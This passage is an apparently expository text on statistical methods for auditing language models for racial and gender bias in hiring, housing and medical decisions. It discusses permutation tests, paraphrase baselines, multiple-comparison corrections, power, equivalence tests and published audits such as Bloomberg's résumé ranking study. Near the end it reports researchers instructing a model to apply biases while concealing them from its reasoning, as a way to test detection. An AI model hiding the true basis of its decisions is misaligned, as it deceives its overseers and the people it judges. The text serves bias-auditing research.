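Gemini's results are harder to interpret, because changing only the name flipped more ratings than changing both name and gender. Young and Matthews suggest that a name that fits the patient's gender stabilizes the rating. A simpler explanation is that they sent the smaller edits through a different provider from the original cases, and that differences between the providers caused many of the flips. This would also explain why a third edit, which removed the name and gender but kept the age, flipped 18.0% of ratings, almost the same as the other two.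 A placebo edit is informative only if it runs on the same system as the edit it is compared with.

### Building a permutation test from same-group swaps

Same-group swaps can also provide a p-value. If a name's group makes no difference, two names from different groups should get answers about as similar as two names from the same group. The housing charity could test this in five steps:

1. Estimate the probability of "yes" for every name in every file.
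2. For every two names, average the size of the difference across the twenty files.
3. Take the average difference between names from different groups and subtract the average difference between names from the same group. Call the result T.
4. Shuffle the group labels among the twenty names, keeping ten in each group, and recalculate T. Do this 9,999 times.
5. Count the shuffles in which T is at least as large as the real value, add 1, and divide by 10,000. This is the p-value.

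Suppose names from the same group differ by 4 points on average and names from different groups by 5, so T, the difference between these averages, is 1 point. If 299 of 9,999 shuffles give a T of at least 1 point, the p-value is (299 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.03. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real arrangement, so the p-value can never be zero.

The second step compares names file by file, so this test can detect effects that cancel out in the average gap. To test the group gap itself, the charity can shuffle the labels the same way but calculate the gap instead of T.

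A permutation test's comparison depends on what the researcher shuffles. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) pools repeated answers to an original and an altered prompt, then shuffles the answers. This tests whether editing the prompt changes the answers more than rerunning it would, so with enough answers, even a swap between two names from the same group, such as Emily and Anne, could give a significant result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines AI-written summaries of résumés and shuffles the name labels within each set of matching résumés. This keeps differences between résumés from affecting the comparison, but if the same few names recur throughout, the effect of one name can still look like a group effect. In that audit, sentence length differed between groups by less than 0.71 tokens, which was statistically significant but far too small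 to matter.

The reference also has to be calculated in the same way as the effect, from the same number of values. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mistake of this kind in an earlier draft, which divided the spread between the highest and lowest of six name groups by the difference between two reruns and treated the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as substantial disparity. Six random numbers usually spread further apart than two. For normally distributed noise, the expected spread is 2.53 standard deviations for six numbers and 1.13 for two, so the ratio would be about 2.25 even if the names had no effect. The fair comparison is with the spread of six reruns.

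### The paraphrase baseline

Zihao Yang, Mosh Levy, Yoav Goldberg and Byron Wallace make the fullest case for comparing demographic edits with paraphrases in *Compared to What?* They argue that every edit combines the intended change with an incidental change in wording, so a changed answer doesn't show which one caused it. They address this by measuring how much answers change under a paraphrase, and attributing to the demographic edit only the change beyond that amount.

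The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the demographic edit. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in a set of medical prompts, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could manage at home, compared with 14% when they reworded 60% of the tokens. They therefore had GPT-5.2 change as many tokens in each paraphrase as the demographic edit changed. In one case, the gender edit changed one of 58 tokens, and the paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

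The first test used 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, leaving out those where gender was relevant. Changing the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of a small model's answers, and paraphrasing flipped 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). A larger model changed its answers less often, 7.4% of the time for gender and 6.0% for paraphrases. That difference was significant (p = 0.04), so even on this test, rewording alone did not explain the full effect of changing gender.

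Yang and colleagues then reanalyzed MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions with three yes-or-no questions about treatment. Its creators had concluded that changes in gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced clinicians. The reanalysis covered two Llama models and four edits: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases and adding colorful language. With three questions and five measures of change, this made 120 tests. After a correction for the number of tests, only 5 showed a larger effect than the paraphrase, all for colorful language on the smaller model. Neither gender edit showed a larger effect on any measure than the paraphrase or than adding an irrelevant sentence about a family member.

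Using reruns of the same prompts as the baseline, instead of paraphrases, would have led to a different conclusion. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 changed the answers more than sampling noise did, but 12 of these 14 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Two of the 12 were gender edits and the other ten were changes of style. Yang and colleagues point out that the two tests use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference in results.

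Yang and colleagues reanalyzed DiscrimEval, a set of decision scenarios that state a person's age, race and gender. In 70 scenarios, they compared 14 altered profiles with a white 60-year-old man and measured the raw shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 50% to 73%. But none of the 14 contrasts exceeded the paraphrase baseline on either model.

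Two checks suggest that the method can detect real effects without readily producing false ones. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender flipped 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far more than paraphrasing did. Making the patient a year older, which should not affect the answer, had no clear effect beyond the paraphrasing baseline. On the smaller model, only one of the five measures passed the 5% significance threshold, and it did so narrowly.

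The method also found a real gender bias when tested on Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by roughly 40%. The flip rate barely reflected this shift. For the larger model, it was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for paraphrases, because the model was so certain about most biographies that a shift of 0.5 couldn't change its answer.

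### Size and direction

Yang and colleagues found the bias in the biographies most clearly with a signed test, which measures whether the female version moves answers in one particular direction. Their main DiscrimEval comparison uses only unsigned measures, which capture how far the answers move. They explain that the signed regression fits less naturally there because each contrast compares a category with a single reference profile. But an unsigned test can miss a shift in one direction, which is the kind of effect bias audits are meant to detect.

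Suppose a model approves each of 70 applications with probability 0.50. Changing the name raises this to 0.55 for every application, while paraphrasing raises it to 0.55 for half of them and lowers it to 0.45 for the rest. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, one of the paper's unsigned measures, runs from 0 for identical answer probabilities to 1 for completely different ones.

| | New name | Paraphrase |
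|---|---|---|
| Change in 35 applications | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Change in the other 35 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Average size of change | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.0018 | 0.0018 |
| Expected flip rate | 50% | 50% |
| Average signed change | +5 points | 0 |

All three unsigned measures are the same for the name and the paraphrase, so an unsigned test would find no difference between them, however many applications the researcher added. But the name gives one group a 5-point advantage, while the paraphrase favors neither group on average. If paraphrases move each answer up or down at random, the average change over 70 applications has a standard error of only 0.6 points, so a signed test would easily detect the name effect.

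The DiscrimEval shifts may contain an effect of this kind. On both Llama models, all six contrasts that changed race or gender raised the log-odds of "yes", whereas random sensitivity to wording should raise it in some contrasts and lower it in others. This is only suggestive, because all six share the same reference profile, and a quirk of that profile would affect every comparison. The shift of 1.00 would be significant at the 5% level in a simple signed test against zero, unless the standard deviation of the shifts across scenarios were above about 4.2. A fuller test would also subtract the average signed shift under the paraphrases, which may not be zero.

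A null result against the paraphrase baseline therefore means the study found no evidence that the demographic edit changed answers more than a similar amount of rewording did. It doesn't show that the groups get equal treatment, because random effects of wording even out across applicants, while a consistent name effect repeatedly affects the same group. Yang and colleagues also caution that an effect indistinguishable from the baseline may still be present. With 70 scenarios per contrast, the study could also have missed a moderate difference in size between the effects of the demographic edit and the paraphrases.

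Signed and unsigned tests also disagree in real audits. Morla and colleagues gave four models invented profiles for hiring, lending and triage under names from six groups. In four of the hiring comparisons, the groups differed consistently, with names of White men scoring lowest each time, but the differences were too small to widen the overall spread beyond noise. In two other comparisons, the spread was wider than noise, but no group consistently scored above the others.

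### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

A paraphrase is a fair baseline only if it preserves everything relevant to the decision. If a rental file says that a tenant "has always paid on time" and the paraphrase says "has generally paid on time", a good model should be less likely to offer a viewing. That change would raise the baseline and could hide a real name effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that in medicine even a small rewording can shift the emphasis or make a patient seem less reliable.

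A paraphrase that changes as many tokens as a name swap isn't necessarily a fair comparison, because some words matter more than others. A name should carry no weight in a decision about a tenant, but the words describing income or rent arrears should carry a lot. An auditor can have people check the paraphrases for changes in meaning, and use several for each case so that a single bad one has less influence.

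Same-group name swaps mostly avoid the problem, since replacing Emily with Anne doesn't change the facts in the file. They are therefore the better baseline when only the name changes. Paraphrases are more useful when no equivalent swap exists. For example, an auditor who changes "he" to "she" has no other male pronoun to swap in for comparison. Most of Yang and colleagues' experiments changed gender words or stated labels instead of names.

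## Multiple comparisons and choices made during analysis

Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests on their patient descriptions, so about six would have passed the 5% threshold by chance even if no edit had more effect than a paraphrase. Name-substitution studies can easily involve that many tests. Suppose the housing charity compares Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names on three tasks and four models, for a total of 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 tests. If names make no difference and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^36, or about 84%. With two outcomes and four prompt wordings, there are 288 tests, and about 14 would be significant by chance.

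Gao and colleagues made one comparison per model for each trait, which came to 27 comparisons, 14 for race and 13 for gender. Young and Matthews made 1,386 in their audit of pain care. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared several résumés with and without names, across several models and groups, and found scattered effects. One version of DeepSeek gave higher ratings only to female names on a human resources résumé, and one version of ChatGPT gave higher ratings only to Black names on an underqualified résumé. Isolated results like these can arise by chance when there are many tests, but a real effect limited to one model and one résumé would also produce them.

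### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/36 = 0.0014, which requires a gap of about 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96. The correction keeps the chance of even one false finding at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, but it also misses more real effects.

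The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k/m, where m is the number of tests. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as a finding, along with every smaller one. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented set of ten tests, where the other five are above 0.2.

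| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Without a correction, the researcher would report five findings. Benjamini-Hochberg leaves four of them, and Bonferroni leaves one. Bonferroni suits an audit in which a single false accusation would do serious harm, and Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first search for problems that someone will check again. Benjamini-Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent, and also under some kinds of positive correlation.

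A hierarchical model estimates all the gaps together instead of adjusting thresholds. It assumes that the true gaps vary around a common average, and it pulls each estimate toward that average, more strongly when the estimate is noisy:

adjusted gap = average gap + [s²/(s² + e²)] × (measured gap − average gap)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true gaps and e is the standard error of the measured one. If the average gap is 2 points, s is 2 and e is 4, a measured gap of 10 points shrinks to 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.6. The method counters the exaggeration that the largest estimates tend to have, but it doesn't guarantee a particular rate of false findings. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, favor such models but warn that the results can depend heavily on the model's assumptions when there are few comparisons.

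None of these methods fixes a p-value that was wrong to begin with. In the earlier example with eight names, the naive p-value of about five in a million would easily pass a Bonferroni correction for 36 tests, but allowing for variation between names raised it to 0.12.

### Bloomberg's test of GPT

In March 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favored some racial and gender groups when ranking résumés. The reporters used 100 names for each of eight groups: men and women with typically Asian, Black, Hispanic or White names. They derived the names from North Carolina voter records and census data, according to the project's code repository, *Analyzing OpenAI's GPT for Racial and Gender Bias* (2024).

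For each of four jobs, the reporters had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés, which they edited to match on education, experience and last job title. They randomly gave each résumé a name from a different group, shuffled the order and asked the model to rank all eight. They repeated this about 1,000 times per job. They used so many names that each appeared only about ten times, so the quirks of any one name could have little influence on the results.

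In *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, a project summary for the Online Journalism Awards, Bloomberg reports that names typical of Asian women came first for a financial analyst job more than twice as often as names typical of Black men. For a software engineering job, Black women's names came first 11% of the time. An unbiased model would put each group first about 125 times, or 12.5% of the time.

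In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Lerner checked the published counts for statistical significance and found that many of the differences could be due to chance. Lerner works for interviewing.io, which runs mock interviews and connects engineers with employers, so the company has a commercial interest in how well AI judges candidates.

Lerner used a chi-squared test, which calculates (count − 125)²/125 for each group, adds up the eight results and compares the total with what chance would produce. A single test covers all eight groups, which avoids making 28 comparisons between pairs. These are the p-values:

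| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | below 0.0001 | 0.20 |
| HR specialist | below 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| Software engineer | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Retail manager | 0.22 | 0.67 |

Lerner's text gives 0.24 instead of 0.17 for GPT-4 and software engineers. Neither figure is significant.

GPT-3.5's results for financial analysts and HR specialists remain significant after a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction for eight tests. Lerner's statement that Bloomberg's data contain no evidence of racial bias is therefore wrong for GPT-3.5, by Lerner's own figures. A chi-squared test on eight groups shows that the counts are uneven but not which groups are responsible. The evidence of racial bias is strongest for the financial analyst job, where Bloomberg's comparison of Asian women and Black men involves race. The HR result may mostly reflect gender, since Bloomberg reported that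 the model seldom put men's names first for that job.

The evidence that GPT-4 was biased is weak. Fisher's method, which combines several p-values into one, gives about 0.11 for the four jobs together, or 0.13 using Lerner's other figure for software engineers. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was unbiased, and Lerner acknowledges that 10,000 rankings might reveal a difference that 1,000 do not.

One discrepancy remains in the software engineering result. Bloomberg wrote that Black women's 11% was 36% lower than the rate for the best-performing group, which implies a top rate of about 17%. Counts of 110 and 172 would give a p-value of about 0.004 even if the other six groups had equal counts, far below Lerner's figures. Bloomberg may instead have calculated the percentage relative to Black women's rate, since 15% is 36% higher than 11%. With a top rate of 15%, the counts would fit Lerner's p-value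 for GPT-3.5 fairly well. Lerner asked Bloomberg to clarify its findings and offered to retract the criticism if the reporters had used a different significance test. Bloomberg doesn't appear to have published a reply.

### The four-fifths rule

Bloomberg also wrote that GPT-3.5's preferences were strong enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination (quoted in FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings*, 2024). Under the best-known US benchmark, the four-fifths rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The callback rates in the 2004 résumé experiment fail this test, with a ratio of 6.45/9.65 = 0.67, while the charity's original audit passes with 57/62 = 0.92.

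When there are many groups, an unbiased model often fails the four-fifths rule by chance. If eight equally treated groups share 1,000 top places, each group averages 125 places, with a standard deviation of about 10. The lowest count is typically about 110 and the highest about 140, a ratio of 0.79, and the model would fail the rule nearly two-thirds of the time.

The main reason is that the four-fifths rule compares the highest and lowest groups, which nobody knows until the results are in. If the researcher had picked two of the eight groups beforehand, one would fall below four-fifths of the other only about 8% of the time. More data also help. With 10,000 top places, the lowest and highest groups typically get about 1,200 and 1,300, a ratio of 0.92.

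Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a larger difference may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, while a smaller difference may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. An auditor should therefore report the ratio and a significance test together.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues studied 4 million real applications screened with games from the vendor pymetrics. In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, Bana explains that they flagged a group only if its recommendation rate was below 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference was statistically significant. They tested each position separately so that opposite biases in different jobs could not cancel out. This is a good reason to run many tests, although running more tests makes it more important to correct for multiple comparisons.

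The rule may soon lose much of its official standing. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines containing it are unlawful, and the federal government's personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, planned to rescind parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. The statistical problem applies to any benchmark that compares the highest and lowest of several groups.

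### Choices made after seeing the data

A researcher can have a multiple-comparisons problem after running only one test. Gelman and Loken call this the garden of forking paths. The researcher looks at the data, chooses a reasonable analysis and gets a significant result, but different data would have led to a different choice that seemed just as reasonable. A p-value describes what would happen across all the data sets that chance could have produced, so it has to account for the analyses the researcher would have run on those data sets too.

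Suppose the charity plans to compare White and Black names overall and, if it finds no significant difference, to compare them separately among men and women. A gap in only one group would seem to fit a stereotype, either about Black men or about single mothers. If names have no effect, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of the three comparisons is significant, but the charity might report only one of them.

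Gelman and Loken illustrate the problem with two 2013 psychology papers about the menstrual cycle. One defined peak fertility as days 6–14, compared those days with the rest of the cycle, and reported that women in general were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, left out the remaining days, and reported an effect on voting intentions that differed between single and married women. Each of these choices was defensible, but so were many others. Gelman and Loken stress that researchers who make such choices need not be dishonest or even aware of the alternatives.

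A name-substitution study has similar forks:

- Name list: the researcher may replace a list after deciding that some names are poor signals of race.
- Reference group: the comparison may be with White men, with all other applicants, or with a file that has no name.
- Prompt: a researcher who tries five wordings may keep the one that "works", meaning the one that shows a gap.
- Exclusions: "it depends" may count as "no", as missing data, or as a reason to drop the whole file.

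In the earlier example, dropping Darnell from the eight names made the result significant. That decision is a fork of the first kind. A researcher could justify it by arguing that Darnell sounds older than the other names, but might never have thought of that argument if Darnell had scored 60%.

### Preregistration, new data and reporting every reasonable analysis

Preregistration means publishing the full plan for collecting and analyzing the data before collecting them. The charity's plan would include the names, files, prompts, model versions, number of runs, coding rules and main test. Vohra and Ravikiran preregistered their main test. A reader can then take the p-value for that test at face value, provided its other assumptions hold, and treat everything else as exploratory.

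Pilot runs can undermine preregistration, because an auditor can test dozens of prompts on a model in an afternoon and then preregister the one that showed the largest gap. The plan should therefore list the pilots and their results. Preregistration also doesn't fix a bad design. If the chosen Black names are all associated with poverty, the result will mix race with class even if the researcher preregistered the list.

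Gelman and Loken say that preregistration would be impractical for most of their own research, in which they often analyze familiar public data and develop hypotheses along the way. Where new data are easy to get, they recommend an exploratory study followed by a preregistered replication. They cite Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perception, then repeated the study before publishing. The replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, but its p-value was 0.59.

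This approach suits language models because a replication may cost only a few dollars. The charity could set aside half of its names and files, explore the other half freely, and then run one fixed test on the half it set aside. The names and files have to be new, because rerunning the same prompts would mostly reproduce the same gap.

The researcher can also report every reasonable analysis, in what is called a multiverse or specification-curve analysis. Three name lists, two reference groups, four prompts and two exclusion rules make 48 versions of the charity's audit. Reporting the median gap, the full range and the choices that change the sign would show whether the conclusion depends on one decision. But the 48 results come from overlapping data, so 40 significant results wouldn't be 40 independent confirmations. For an overall p-value, the charity could shuffle the group labels among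 the names many times, recalculate all 48 gaps each time, and find the share of shuffles in which the median gap is at least as far from zero as the real one.

### Counting significant tests

Many audits summarize results by counting how many tests favor each group, a practice called vote counting. In a widely cited example, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) found that 85.1% of tests favored White names.

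Wilson and Caliskan studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. They put 80 names on 554 real résumés, compared these résumés with 571 job descriptions and selected the 10% most similar to each description. They then used a chi-squared test to check whether Black and White names were equally common among those selected, and repeated it for each combination of three models and nine occupations, making 27 tests. White names were favored in 85.1% of the tests (about 23), Black names in 8.6% and neither group in 6.3%, although the last two percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27.

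If the 27 tests were independent and each was equally likely to favor either group, the chance of at least 23 favoring White names would be about 1 in 6,400. But the tests are not independent. They all use the same 40 White and 40 Black first names, each paired with the surname Williams. All three models derive from Mistral-7B, and one is a further-trained version of another. If the White names on the list resemble job descriptions slightly more for reasons unrelated to race, most of the 27 tests will favor White names.

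When every pair of results has correlation r, the average of 27 results is as informative as 27/(1 + 26r) independent ones, or about two if r is 0.5. The individual p-values have a similar problem. For secondary school teachers, the pool consists of 20 résumés, each copied under 80 names, and the chi-squared test treats the selected copies as independent. A Bonferroni correction wouldn't fix this, because it adjusts for the number of tests, not the material they share.

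Wilson and Caliskan found that changing their list of names reversed which group was favored in most tests. In the main analysis, they chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large body of text as the Black men's names, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When they used White names of roughly equal frequency instead, Black names were favored in 51.9% of the 27 tests and White names in 22.2%.

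The frequency counts are rough because they include other uses of names such as May, Hope and Virginia. The Black men's names included Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which signal religion as well as race. Religion may therefore have contributed to the study's most striking result, that White men's names were favored over Black men's names in all 27 tests.

The results don't support the broader conclusion that the models prefer White applicants as such, because a different set of White names gave the opposite result. One could still defend the main list as more realistic, since White names tend to be more common in text. The researchers' summary for policymakers, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), repeats the 85.1% figure without mentioning the reversal.

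Vote counting also doesn't show the size of an effect. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (2024) reports that, of eight groups, White women's names were chosen most often in 28 of 40 occupations for GPT-3.5 and 26 of 40 for Llama 3. These counts would be the same whether the names led by a wide margin or by a fraction of a point. Reporting the average gap, with an interval that accounts for the same names being used across occupations, would show how large the lead was.

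The same caution applies to agreement between separate studies. GenderBench's *HiringBloomberg*, a later test of gender bias, reuses Bloomberg's résumés, job descriptions and names. It improves the design by giving the model each set of résumés twice, in the same order, with the men's and women's names swapped. Agreement between its results and Bloomberg's would help rule out random variation between runs, but the names could still bias both in the same way.

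## Statistical power and the practical importance of small effects

Significance tests can mislead in two ways. An audit with hundreds of thousands of answers can detect a gap too small to affect many people, and a news report may present it as serious discrimination. An audit with a few dozen answers can miss a large gap, and a developer may present the nonsignificant result as proof of fairness. To avoid both errors, a reader needs to know how small a gap the audit could have found and how large a gap would matter.

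*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of gender bias in student essays written with AI help, had about 20 essays per gender in each condition. With a neutral assistant, the gender difference was 0.22 standard deviations and not significant. The paper attributes the lack of significance to low statistical power "rather than absent bias", but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to +0.8 standard deviations, so there may be no difference or a large one.

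### The minimum detectable effect

Power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that the study would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a test at the 5% threshold, it is

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant. If the true gap were exactly that large, random error would push half of all estimates below the threshold. For 80% of estimates to exceed the threshold, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger.

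Small studies miss most modest effects and exaggerate the ones they find. The charity's original audit of 400 prompts had a standard error of 4.9 points, so its minimum detectable effect was about 14 points. If the true gap were 5 points, the audit would have had less than a one-in-five chance of finding it, and any statistically significant estimate would have been at least 9.6 points, nearly twice the true gap.

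With separate, independent answers for each group and a "yes" rate near 50%, the number needed to detect a one-point gap is

n = 2 × 0.25 × (2.8/0.01)² ≈ 39,000 answers per group

A half-point gap would take four times as many.

### How pairing reduces the number of answers

Pairing helps because only the pairs in which the answer changes add noise to the gap. If the flip rate is the share of such pairs, the standard error is roughly √(flip rate / number of pairs), so the number of pairs needed is the flip rate times (2.8/gap)².

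| Flip rate | Pairs needed to detect a one-point gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 39,200 |
| 20% | 15,700 |
| 10% | 7,800 |
| 5% | 3,900 |

At a flip rate of 50%, the two answers agree no more often than independent coin tosses, and pairing adds no statistical power. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which applies the same formula to video models, points out that the minimum detectable effect therefore depends on the particular comparison as well as the sample size.

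Vohra and Ravikiran collected 600 yes-or-no hiring decisions for each racial group. Without pairing, their minimum detectable effect would have been about 8 points. But every name appeared with the same twelve profiles at temperature 0, which lowered it to 0.47 points. That precision applies to those twelve profiles, and the gap might differ in others.

An analysis that ignores pairing loses this advantage. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) searched for hidden influences on seven models' decisions about jobs, loans and university places. It reported 52 effects that passed a strict paired test, but only 35 had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero, probably because the intervals were calculated with a method for unpaired data. For example, adding Spanish skills to a résumé raised one model's acceptance rate by 4.0 points, with a reported interval of 0.3 to 7.7.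 The p-value from the paired test implies an interval of about 2.4 to 5.6.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small effects harder to detect. In Arcuschin and colleagues' calculations, the smallest gap that 800 pairs with a 20% flip rate can reveal rises from 4.4 points at the 5% threshold to 6.5 points at the 0.1% threshold.

As with the standard error, extra runs lower the minimum detectable effect only up to a point. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, it falls from 13.2 points with one run per question to 7.5 with ten, but unlimited runs would still leave it at 6.6. In the earlier example with ten names per group and 40,000 answers, the charity could reliably detect only a difference of about 8 points or more between Black and White names in general.

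### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test can show that an effect is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. If the margin is 2 points, the researcher runs two tests, one to rule out a gap of 2 points or more in favor of White names and the other to rule out a gap that large in favor of Black names. Both tests succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −2 and +2.

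Here are four invented results for the rental audit, judged against that margin.

| Gap | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 2 points? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | −3.1 to 13.1 | No | No | The audit was too small to tell |
| 0.2 | −1.1 to 1.5 | No | Yes | Any gap is below the margin |
| 0.8 | 0.3 to 1.3 | Yes | Yes | There is a gap, but it is below the margin |
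| 5.0 | 3.4 to 6.6 | Yes | No | There is a gap, and it exceeds the margin |

If a report gives only the p-value, readers can't tell the top two rows apart, or the bottom two. Showing equivalence takes about as much data as finding a difference. When the "yes" rate is near 50% and the true gap is zero, an unpaired audit needs about 43,000 answers per group for an 80% chance of confirming that the gap is smaller than one percentage point.

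Whether a gap counts as negligible depends on the margin, which should be based on the consequences of the decision. A charity might ask how many lost viewings per thousand applicants it would accept. The four-fifths rule would be a poor guide, since at a 62% approval rate it allows a gap of 12 points. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares models that were all near the top of a scale and uses a margin of 5 points, because the next group of models was 30 to 48 points away. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see whether the choice affects the conclusion.

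Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from an earlier study's results. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names on a five-point scale. This difference differed significantly from zero before correction for multiple tests, but it was also significantly smaller than the earlier study's 0.090. This shows that the earlier effect did not carry over at full size, but not that the remaining difference is harmless.

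Some researchers calculate the narrowest equivalence margin their data support instead of choosing one beforehand, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. This is useful, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that the figure only rules out larger effects. It isn't evidence of equivalence, because any data set, however noisy, is "equivalent" within some margin.

### Planted disparities

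A planted disparity is a known difference that researchers insert to check whether their audit can find it. The charity could change a random 5% of the "yes" answers for Black names to "no" and see whether its analysis reports a gap about 3 points larger. Vohra and Ravikiran added disparities of four sizes to their medical triage rankings.

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
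| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates increase with the size of the planted disparity, but only the two larger disparities are distinguishable from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the effects in dispute are smaller than those two. Detecting a planted disparity supports a null result only if the disparity is about as small as the effect the researchers want to rule out.

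Changing the answers tests only the statistics, so to test the whole audit, researchers have to make the model itself biased. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favor or penalize certain traits without mentioning them in its reasoning. Their method detected 85% of these biases and always identified their direction correctly. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) introduced bias during training by giving a toxic-comment classifier wrong labels more often for some groups. Deliberately added biases may still be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

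### The audit of pain care

Clinicians in the United States treat pain less in racial and ethnic minority patients than in White patients. Young and Matthews ran two studies that were not preregistered to test whether language models do the same.

In Study 1, four small open models assessed six invented emergency and surgical cases, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone. The patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name, with two names for each of the eight identities. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. Young and Matthews compared the responses for each identity with those for a White man on the same case and random seed.

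In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the models copied it every time. An audit of these answers would have found perfect equality without testing the models' judgment, so the researchers removed the rating.

Young and Matthews expected names to reveal a bias that explicit labels might suppress, but neither cue produced a difference that remained significant after correction. The largest difference in pain ratings was 0.12 points. One model, Gemma 3 12B, rated every other identity slightly higher than White men when the prompts gave only names. Most of this difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other identities scored 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker on average, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh, the other White man. With only Greg Baker for comparison, the study might have reported that the model rates minority patients' pain higher.

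All differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within one point, even when the analysis treated the six cases as a sample from a larger population. The results for strong opioids were much less precise. Some intervals for the difference in recommendation rates reached −25 or +20 percentage points, so Study 1 could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

Study 2 covered 17 models in 24 configurations, some with reasoning switched on. It reused the six cases, added 50 written by a clinician, and collected 58,080 responses. For the new cases, the models also decided whether to offer an opioid and whether to give the higher of two doses. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the false discovery rate.

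That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because 672 of the comparisons used only the six original cases. With six cases, the test can't give a p-value below 0.031, which would pass the correction only if more than 860 of the 1,386 comparisons had p-values that low. The equivalence tests on the 50 new cases are more informative, with 238 comparisons for each outcome.

| Outcome | Equivalent within a narrow margin | Equivalent within a wider margin | Margin that covers all 238 |
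|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 237 within 0.25 points | 238 within 0.5 points | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 170 within 5 percentage points | 229 within 10 | 16.3 |
| Higher dose | 118 within 5 percentage points | 222 within 10 | 15.7 |

Young and Matthews set the main margin for pain ratings at one point because patients with chronic pain generally regard a change of about two points as important. They concede that this margin is generous, since a change in one patient's pain is different from a bias between groups. The tighter margins remove most of the concern about generosity for pain ratings, but not for opioids.

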